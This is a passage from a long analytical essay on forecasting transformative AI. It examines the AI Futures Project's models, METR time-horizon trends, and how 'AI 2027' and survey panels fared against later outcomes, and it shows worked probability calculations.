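In June 2025 titotal, a blogger who had examined the model's code, published a long critique. Its most important target was the assumption about how time horizons grow. The forecasters gave substantial probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If every doubling is 10% quicker than the last and the first takes d months, the total time for an unlimited number of doublings is

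d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In the illustration above, it would reach 2,000 hours after 25 months instead of 37, and tripling the requirement would add only about two months.

The starting point also has little effect, so choosing this curve largely fixes the date regardless of how capable AI is now. An AI whose horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 seconds instead of 3.1 hours would still reach 2,000 hours in about 36 months. titotal argued that the assumption lacked good support and fitted past time horizons poorly, and that the data were not enough to choose between several curves with very different futures.

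The modellers had a reason for such a curve. If AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, and steady doubling would never get it there. This argument supports an eventual speed-up in the doublings, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has already started or how large it is. Forecast dates in the next few years depend on both.

In their reply, the modellers accepted several of titotal's other points. They agreed that a graph they had posted online misrepresented the model's typical run, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and conceded that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. They defended other choices, such as guessing the highest possible RE-Bench score, as better than leaving the step out. The critique was useful because the code was public, so people who doubted the model's forecast could rerun it,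 which they cannot do with a survey respondent's forecast.

### The rebuilt model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model that forecasts progress all the way to superintelligence. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with the gains from better algorithms, through three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** The modellers extend METR's trend and guess what horizon an automated coder needs, which fixes the effective compute required. They then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up AI research, and for the possibility that the doublings get quicker.
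2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. When AI matches the best human researcher at this, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher, able to do all AI research without people.
3. **Self-improvement.** The model now runs with AI doing the research. Its main milestones are "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

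The speed of the last stage depends on whether AI gets better at finding new ideas faster than new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI's abilities first double in six months. If each doubling takes 80% as long as the last, any number of doublings can fit into 30 months. If each takes 20% longer than the last, the fifth alone takes about a year. The simulations range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until more computing power arrives. With Lifland's inputs, 26% of runs got from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years.

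With median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while the new one predicted it in 2032. The AI Futures Project attributes the change mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and says the better modelling shifted its views more than the new evidence did.

### Where two modellers disagree

People who disagree about timelines can run the same simulation with different inputs. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved in April 2026 from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In December, both had assumed that time horizons would double every 5.5 months. By April, Kokotajlo expected them to double every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder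 needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The hand calculation gives a rough estimate of how much these changes shift the forecast. With a starting point of 3.1 hours, lowering the requirement from three working years to one brings the forecast forward by about nine months at the old doubling time. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months then brings it forward by another 14 months. The total is nearly two years, close to the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's median moved. But the half-month difference between his doubling time and Lifland's accounts for only about five months of the two years between their medians. The rest must come from other inputs and from the adjustments each makes after seeing the model's results.

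Two years is small compared with each forecaster's uncertainty. In December, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. One of the AI Futures Project modellers explained in a comment that the later outcomes are spread over many years because they project that growth in computing power and the research workforce will slow over time. A few disappointing years could therefore leave the forecasters less certain than before.

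Lifland widened the distribution from his simulation, moving the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085 to allow for mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data.

Only some of the inputs come from data, and the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. Such guesses can change with a little more thought. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking more closely at his numbers, he decided he was close to Lifland and remarked that his views were evidently not very stable.

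### Three ways to place the automated coder

By August 2026 the modellers were unhappy with relying on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. An AI's measured horizon also depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at four months per doubling.

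The August model therefore added two other ways of estimating the effective compute that an automated coder needs. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Each modeller weighted the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and combined their results, so the forecast is now a weighted sum of simulations.

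In the authors' simple version of the uplift method, where uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The number of doublings is

log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 4.2

which takes 21 months and ends in May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's typical value, adds less than four months. Uplift thus largely avoids the problem of not knowing the finishing line.

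It has a different weakness, because it depends on how much AI speeds up programmers now, and nobody is sure of that. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. In an April survey of Anthropic employees, the average was 4. With his other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives an automated coder in September 2027, and 1.04 gives one in spring 2030. Uncertainty about the current uplift therefore shifts the forecast by more than two and a half years, and better measurements could remove much of that uncertainty now.

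The methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and each method uses the same forecast of effective compute growth. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his inputs for it.

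Brendan Halstead, the third modeller, thought his simulation was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%.

### As fast as technically feasible

The August update also changed the forecasts to assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or industry slowdown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the group had not thought much before then about whether to assume this. The group's supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none.

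Readers who want the probability of what will actually happen have to adjust for a possible slowdown themselves. Someone who accepts Halstead's 60% by January 2030 but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay the automated coder past that date would get 75% × 60%, or 45%. The new assumption also makes it harder to compare forecasts across 2026, because a small shift between April and August might come from the assumption rather than from evidence about AI.

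### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. METR had investigated AI research inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is a much bigger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, since research also depends on computing power for experiments.

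In the August simulations, fewer than 4% of runs had AI speeding up progress that much by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive of the group.

The modellers responded by filtering the runs. They kept the model and its input distributions but discarded every run that didn't match the 1.7-fold acceleration. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They compared this with several simpler forecasts:

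| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each capability gain on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

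All of the group's members now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland says in a post quoted by Zvi that his median had been about 2030.

Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from evidence because it amounts to Bayes' rule, with each run treated as a possible world. But when fewer than 4% of 10,000 runs survive, the new forecast comes from combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered unlikely. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and any reason to doubt that is also a reason to doubt the February date. Requiring runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 as well made the predicted date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most runs that pass the November test alone.

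The result also depends heavily on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't fully check. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If that is right, AI contributed less than a 1.7-fold speedup, and filtering for a lower figure would keep many slower runs.

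### What the simulation leaves fixed

Even thousands of runs don't cover every possibility, because they vary only the inputs and all use the equations the modellers chose. A wide interval measures how uncertain the forecasters are if those equations are right. It leaves out the uncertainty they should have about the equations themselves.

The history of the AI Futures models supports this objection. Rebuilding the model in December 2025 moved the forecast date for automated coding by three to five years, more than the evidence from the intervening months had moved it. The old intervals contained the new date, since Lifland's original time-horizon forecast ran to 2039, but Jurkovic's ended in 2033, which left little room for another revision of the same size.

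The November surprise is more ambiguous, because outcomes with a 4% probability do occur and METR's estimate could be wrong. The authors concluded that their model had been wrong and looked for the cause in both its inputs and its structure, but they didn't reach a firm answer.

Tadepalli identifies a structural assumption that matters more for transformative AI than anything about coding. In the AI Futures Model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI is one more milestone in AI research, so faster research brings it closer. Many people who expect a long wait dispute this because they think AI will need data from medicine, business and other fields that it can't gather by doing AI research, however good it is at that research. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives these sceptics little reason to change their minds about the step to TED-AI. The AI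 Futures Project itself calls the model's translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam challenges the METR data that the model starts from. He argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and that the length of task AI can do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend implied. If that result is representative, drawing other doubling times from METR's data won't fix the problem, because the model would still be extending the wrong series. The uplift method avoids this problem, but it relies partly on employees' reports of their own productivity.

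The objection doesn't apply to structural choices that the modellers can turn into inputs, as they did with the shape of time-horizon growth. The public version of the model lets users choose steady or slowing growth. In August, Halstead went further by giving each run a random maximum time from automated coder to TED-AI, to allow for the automation of hardware research. In a quarter of runs, he also set a minimum of six months in case of delays that the equations omit. These corrections are crude, but they make the distribution reflect doubts about the model's structure.

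Doubts that no input can express need a separate model and a weight. Suppose a simulation gives TED-AI a 50% chance by the end of 2027, within the range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November. A reader has 60% credence in its account of the step from AI research to general ability, and 40% in a rival account under which the need for outside data leaves only a 5% chance by then. The reader's probability is

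0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%

The 60% figure is a judgement rather than a simulation result, and it affects the answer more than another million runs would. The most useful test of the AI Futures Model would be to compare it with an equally detailed rival model in which AI masters AI research years before it can do most other work.

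## Checking both methods against what has happened

Nobody can give a forecast of transformative AI a final score yet, because there is no agreed way to tell whether the event has happened. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But survey respondents, panellists and modellers have also predicted test scores, company revenues and time horizons for the years in between, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

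### What a score can show

One question in the Persuasion Tournament is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The median forecast was 1% for superforecasters and 3% for all experts, and Hadshar gives 9% for the five experts who specialised in AI. Whatever the outcome, the groups' Brier scores (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) will not differ by much. If Bostrom has not affirmed it, the scores will be 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.008, all nearly perfect. If he has, they will be 0.98, 0.94 and 0.83, all much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%.

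Forecasts of dates need a different check. If they are well calibrated, about half of all events should happen before their 50% dates and half after, so a single miss shows very little. The 90% intervals should contain the outcome nine times in ten.

Accuracy on short-range questions is only weak evidence of accuracy on long-range ones. Researchers originally defined superforecasters as the top 2% of tournament participants by Brier score. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann object that this kind of research concentrates on accuracy and doesn't fully account for how far ahead people can see. People do well on questions that resolve within a year mostly by noticing current trends and extending them sensibly. Whether AI transforms society by 2045 depends on whether those trends last, which a one-year question hardly tests.

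The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares Persuasion Tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, out of 172, with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants so far don't tend to give higher or lower risk estimates than the others. Short-run skill might still help with long-run forecasts, since nobody knows yet which long-run estimates are right.

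Rival views can also make the same predictions for years. The blog Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion in AI capabilities and people who expect a slower, more complicated path don't disagree much about what will happen before "strong AGI". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied that there will be plenty of relevant evidence before then, though people will have to interpret it carefully. Both could be right. Suppose one view gives some test result a 60% chance and the other gives it 50%. Someone who thought the views equally likely beforehand should be only 55% confident in the first after seeing that result, and would need many such results to become sure.

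### Public predictions before 2012

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. More than a third placed it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of when that was. This pattern suggests that forecasters were choosing dates that felt comfortably far off rather than responding to evidence. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts.

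The second finding was a mistake. Katja Grace noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the analysis had relied on a misread spreadsheet column. The first finding is sounder, but it is based on public statements, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who expect nothing for a century. The known failures are also all predictions of early dates, because a prediction for 2060 can't have failed yet.

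AI Impacts' respondents put their 50% date for HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 24 in 2023 and about 18 in December 2024. They have clearly been responding to something, although the latest answer falls within the old range of 15 to 25 years.

### The 2016 survey's milestones

AI Impacts also asks about nearer milestones, and some of the dates forecast in its 2016 survey have passed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found those forecasts very accurate. For example, the 352 respondents expected AI to write high-school history essays by about 2023, which few people outside the field would have predicted. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% interval. They were nearly sure AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by the time of the article, but it had not.

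According to an article in Asterisk, the 2016 respondents would have inspired awe if not for AI Impacts' second survey in 2022. The later answers make the 2016 ones look less like the product of a settled understanding. Respondents to the newer surveys gave later dates for most of the tasks carried over from 2016. If the 2016 dates were about right, many of those revisions went in the wrong direction, even after six years of rapid progress.

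The accurate milestone dates don't validate the HLMI date from the 2016 survey either. The same respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061, and in the latest round that date is 2042. Writing a school essay was seven years away, and respondents could see early versions of the technology. They had nothing comparable for judging when machines would do every task.

### Mathematics and reading in the Persuasion Tournament

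Four of the tournament's resolved questions, which participants answered before ChatGPT came out, were about how well AI would do on standard tests or in competition. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
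| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progressed faster than both groups expected, and superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, superforecasters scored 0.95 and experts 0.84, where a higher score means a larger error. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long expected dangerous AI, gave only a 16% chance in the public bet described in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

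The four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. All four questions depended on how quickly language models would learn to reason, so a forecaster who underestimated that would miss on all of them. Multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent would therefore overstate the surprise. It gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results using the superforecasters' probabilities, and about 1 in 500 using the experts'.

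The Olympiad result may also be less informative than it seems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the potential for the 2025 performance was already visible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the contest, solved one medium-difficulty problem when given four attempts and came close on two others. The gold medal was a small step for someone following the models in 2025. The 2022 forecasters had missed several earlier steps, and the medal was only the most conspicuous result.

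Participants overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were further off both times, so knowing a field well seems to have raised expectations whether or not progress followed. This could explain how experts did better on AI in these years without being better forecasters.

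The Forecasting Research Institute also tried two mechanical rules on all the resolved questions. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual participants didn't beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. Still, it makes sense to work out what a straight extrapolation would give before judging a panel's forecast.

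### A year's progress in three weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute opened wave 8 of its expert panel, LEAP, on 20 April 2026. It asked participants how long AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. The figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

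That immediately exceeded the public's median and came within 20 minutes of the experts'. The experts' answer implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, which matches the trend since 2019 but is slower than the more recent trend. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from the new figure, it would pass 3.4 hours in about four weeks and reach 6.7 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by then.

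One strong model can also be above the trend and be followed by months of little progress, so the experts' median could still turn out to be close. Their longer-range forecast looks harder to defend, because the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and even at the slower rate models would reach it in early 2027.

Individual forecasters have had similar trouble with this measure. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that, of its author's mid-January predictions for the year, the one for the 50% time horizon seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

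### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

A narrative scenario gives no probabilities, so the Brier score doesn't apply. A grader can instead compare the pace of real events with the scenario's timeline. If the scenario places an event 10 months after publication and the event takes 15, the pace is 67%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made this comparison for 15 quantitative predictions and put the overall pace at about 65%.

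The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the 15 predictions. They grouped them by subject and gave each subject equal weight, which produced figures between 58% and 66%. Giving each prediction equal weight would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. In a hypothetical case, suppose seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace, and eight others, two in each of four other subjects, are at half pace. The average over predictions is then 73%, while the average over subjects is 60%.

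They preferred the subject average because they care more about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. This is a good reason, and the choice also gave them the less flattering result.

The individual results varied a great deal:

- AI 2027 had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%.
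- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- A $500 billion valuation for the leading company came in October 2025 instead of June.
- The speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software was well behind.

On time horizons, progress was either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, depending on which prediction is used. The 66% figure comes from comparing actual progress with a curve that the group had posted online, which contained an error. The 104% figure comes from comparing it with a typical run of the April 2025 model, among the runs that reach the story's milestone on schedule. An independent grader might well have held the group to the curve it published.

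Even the 104% offers limited reassurance, because the predicted curve rises gently at first and steeply later. Actual progress could match it closely through 2025 and still fall far behind in 2026. The same model run predicts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching that from May's 3.1 hours would take more than five doublings in under eight months, or one every six weeks.

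Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the pace to revise the scenario's dates. In AI 2027, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

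In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at 70–90%, with 75% as a working figure. The group had also dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had gone badly, so the increase from 65% doesn't show that actual progress had caught up by ten points. The group calculates that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo treated the 75% result as further evidence and moved his forecast one month earlier.

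Predictions that can't be expressed as a pace of progress are the easiest to grade generously. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them on track, though they admitted that some were easy and already true at publication. They had also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was at most two months. In August they conceded that their account of mid-2026 was "more of a miss". In that account, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and concentrates on acquiring computing power, which doesn't seem to have happened.

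### Outside gradings

Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, chose what to predict, estimated several of the outcomes and graded the result. They published their working, so others can check it, and several people have made their own assessments.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, which covers events up to the end of September 2025, called the mid-2025 predictions substantially vindicated and put reality roughly one month behind the scenario. Because the scenario was only six months old, that means progress at about 83% of the predicted pace. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* is less favourable. A commenter on it argues that OSWorld, a test of computer use, probably has serious grading problems.

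The most systematic outside attempt is *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the authors, who follows 53 predictions. By April 2026 the tally was:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The author counts 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. This share rises to 61% without the nine that nobody can test yet, and to 87% without the vague "emerging" group as well. The author also writes that most of the capability predictions are running behind, but lists only four predictions of any kind as behind, so many of the slow ones must be under "emerging". The tally isn't fully independent, because the author checks it against the AI Futures Project's own grading where possible.

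According to the tracker, predictions about danger have come true early. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws without human guidance. In AI 2027, a comparable system appears in early 2027, most of a year later.

Second Thoughts raised a sharper objection to the 65%. The whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the authors' own grading put progress on that measure at only 17% of the predicted pace. The blogger thinks the average mostly reflects less important measures, such as test scores and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that the low figure came mainly from revising the estimate of the starting point. Suppose the authors thought the speed-up was 1.3 at publication and predicted 1.6 a year later, but now believe it rose from 1.0 to 1.3 over that year. The rise of 0.3 matches their prediction, but measured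 from their original starting point of 1.3 it counts as no progress.

His explanation is fair, but it doesn't remove the error. If the scenario needs a certain speed-up before events accelerate, a lower starting point delays everything after it. The assessment of this item may change by the end of 2026, when AI 2027 predicts that AI will be making software research 1.9 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold acceleration at Anthropic in November. That estimate is uncertain and may not measure quite the same thing, but if it holds up, the prediction will have been nearly right.

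### Slow panels and a fast scenario

On these items, panels often predicted slower progress than occurred, and AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred. The evidence is too weak to conclude that surveys generally underestimate the pace of progress or that scenario estimates generally overestimate it.

*AI 2027* described faster progress than its team expected. It was roughly their 80th-percentile case for speed, as one of them repeated in a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder it places in March 2027 would arrive around March 2028, the year Kokotajlo gave as his own median at publication.

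Another scenario estimate, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, was too slow. Its date can't be checked yet, but some of its inputs can. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation but had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and 200% a year multiplies it by 243. The difference is a factor of about 65, which equals four and a half years of the total growth in affordable computation that her report projected.

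Her estimate relied mainly on a study of how quickly researchers had reduced the computing power needed for an old image-recognition task. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on that task, while many remained for the newest systems. She had said this was the input she was least sure of.

The best comparison would be between the two methods' forecasts of the same things over the same period. A survey that the website AI Digest ran at the start of 2025 comes fairly close to allowing this. As Epoch AI reports, 421 people predicted where various measures would stand at the end of the year, and three of the subjects also appear in AI 2027.

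| Subject | AI Digest survey | AI 2027 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% by the end of 2025; result 81% | 85% by mid-2025; result 74.5% | Both too high |
| Annualised revenue | $16 billion for three companies; result $30.4 billion | $18 billion for the leading company; result about $20 billion | Both too low |
| Public concern about AI | 2% of Americans call technology the top problem; result 0.6% | Rising concern; the authors' largest error | Both too high |

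On all three, the survey and the scenario were wrong in the same direction. But the survey's respondents were not representative of the field. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, and the questions reflect the same view of the future as AI 2027. The direction of the errors therefore seems to depend more on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting than on whether they answer a survey or write a scenario.

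This survey also shows that polls don't always underestimate AI progress. Its median forecasts were nearly exact for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills (1.1 against a result of 1.13), and for a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%). They were too low for computer use (60% against 72.6%) and cybersecurity exercises (62% against 82%). The respondents were forecasting only one year ahead, and many had seen strong results from OpenAI's o3 model just before they answered, so their task was much easier than that of the tournament's participants in 2022.

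Over a year of rapid progress, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the survey as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was too small to mean much.

### Test scores and economic effects

Nearly all the items that forecasters can score so far are test results or figures about AI companies, because those are easy to look up. The people who made the forecasts also chose many of these items. This matters because there are signs that test scores don't track AI's effect on society. METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers and found that AI tools from early 2025 made them slower, although models were already solving most of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. A later METR study found a modest speed-up. If high scores don't translate into useful work, panels that underestimated the scores may not have underestimated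 how close transformative AI is.

The AI Digest survey did less well outside the tests. Four of its questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. One, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped that category. For the other three, the median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. However, three questions are very few, and OpenAI was judging its own products.

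Revenue is the main evidence against the idea that economic effects lag behind. The survey's respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else, yet companies earned nearly twice what respondents predicted. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026.

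Second Thoughts calls such sums extraordinary for such a young technology, but still very low for systems as capable as the test scores suggest. When the two companies' combined revenue was about $60 billion a year, it was roughly 0.05% of world output. At that size, even a large error in forecasting revenue is weak evidence about the effect on the whole economy. But if the total tripled every year, it would pass today's world output in about seven years. A forecast of transformative AI by the mid-2030s depends on how far that growth continues, which no forecast that has come due so far has tested.

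## Explaining and combining estimates that disagree

So few long-range forecasts have come due that track records rarely show which of two conflicting estimates to trust. A reader with a survey figure of 20% and a scenario estimate of 60% could simply average them. But the two figures may be about different events, or the whole gap may come from one input that the reader could check. It is better to explain the gap before combining anything:

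1. Put both figures on the same event and the same conditions. If one of them assumes that nobody slows AI down, adjust it for the chance that somebody does.
2. Compare probabilities for the same year. The gap between two median years can be huge when the gap in probability is modest.
3. Find the stage or parameter responsible by copying inputs from one forecast into the other, one at a time.
4. Combine the figures only if a gap remains that you can't resolve.

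### A conflict worked through

Forecasts from LEAP's experts in spring 2026 imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, without assuming that it arrives this century. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The two events are defined more similarly than most, since neither includes physical work. LEAP's AGI also has to be commercially available, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists, which might add a year or two. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that a slowdown would delay such AI beyond 2039 can multiply the project's probability that it arrives by then by 90%.

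A cumulative probability can't fall over time, so the project's forecasters must give at least 35–65% for 2039. Multiplying the midpoint of that range, 50%, by 90% gives at least 45%, compared with LEAP's 20%. Aligning the two forecasts therefore leaves a gap of at least 25 points.

Some of this gap probably comes from when people answered. LEAP's members replied in April and May, before METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That estimate moved Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and it might have changed the forecasts of LEAP's members too. They had also expected AI's time horizon to grow more slowly than its recent trend.

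The rest of the gap may concern what happens after AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Model treats general ability as a further research milestone, while sceptics think AI will also need data from medicine, business and other fields. LEAP's AGI question doesn't show which view its members hold. Asking them for the probability of AI that can do all AI research by 2030, and then for the probability of AGI by 2039 with and without it, would show this. Here are invented answers from a panellist and a modeller:

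| Input | Panellist | Modeller |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research by 2030 | 40% | 80% |
| AGI by 2039 if so | 35% | 70% |
| AGI by 2039 if not | 10% | 20% |
| AGI by 2039 overall | 20% | 60% |

If the panellist adopts only the modeller's first input, the total becomes 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10%, or 30%. If the panellist keeps 40% for the first input and adopts the other two, the total becomes 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%. Because the inputs are multiplied together, each one's share of the 40-point gap depends on the order in which the panellist adopts them. Averaged over the two orders, the first input accounts for 15 points and the other two for 25, so the modeller's view of what follows automated research explains more of the gap than their view of how soon it comes.

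### A survey that collects scenarios

Researchers can use a survey to collect the inputs to a scenario estimate from every respondent. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it.

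Respondents first gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios resemble those in LEAP's first wave, but Karger and colleagues asked how likely each was to be an expert panel's most common choice, not what share of the panel would choose it. Respondents then forecast growth, employment and inequality, both unconditionally and assuming each scenario came true.

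| Group | Probability of moderate or rapid progress | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

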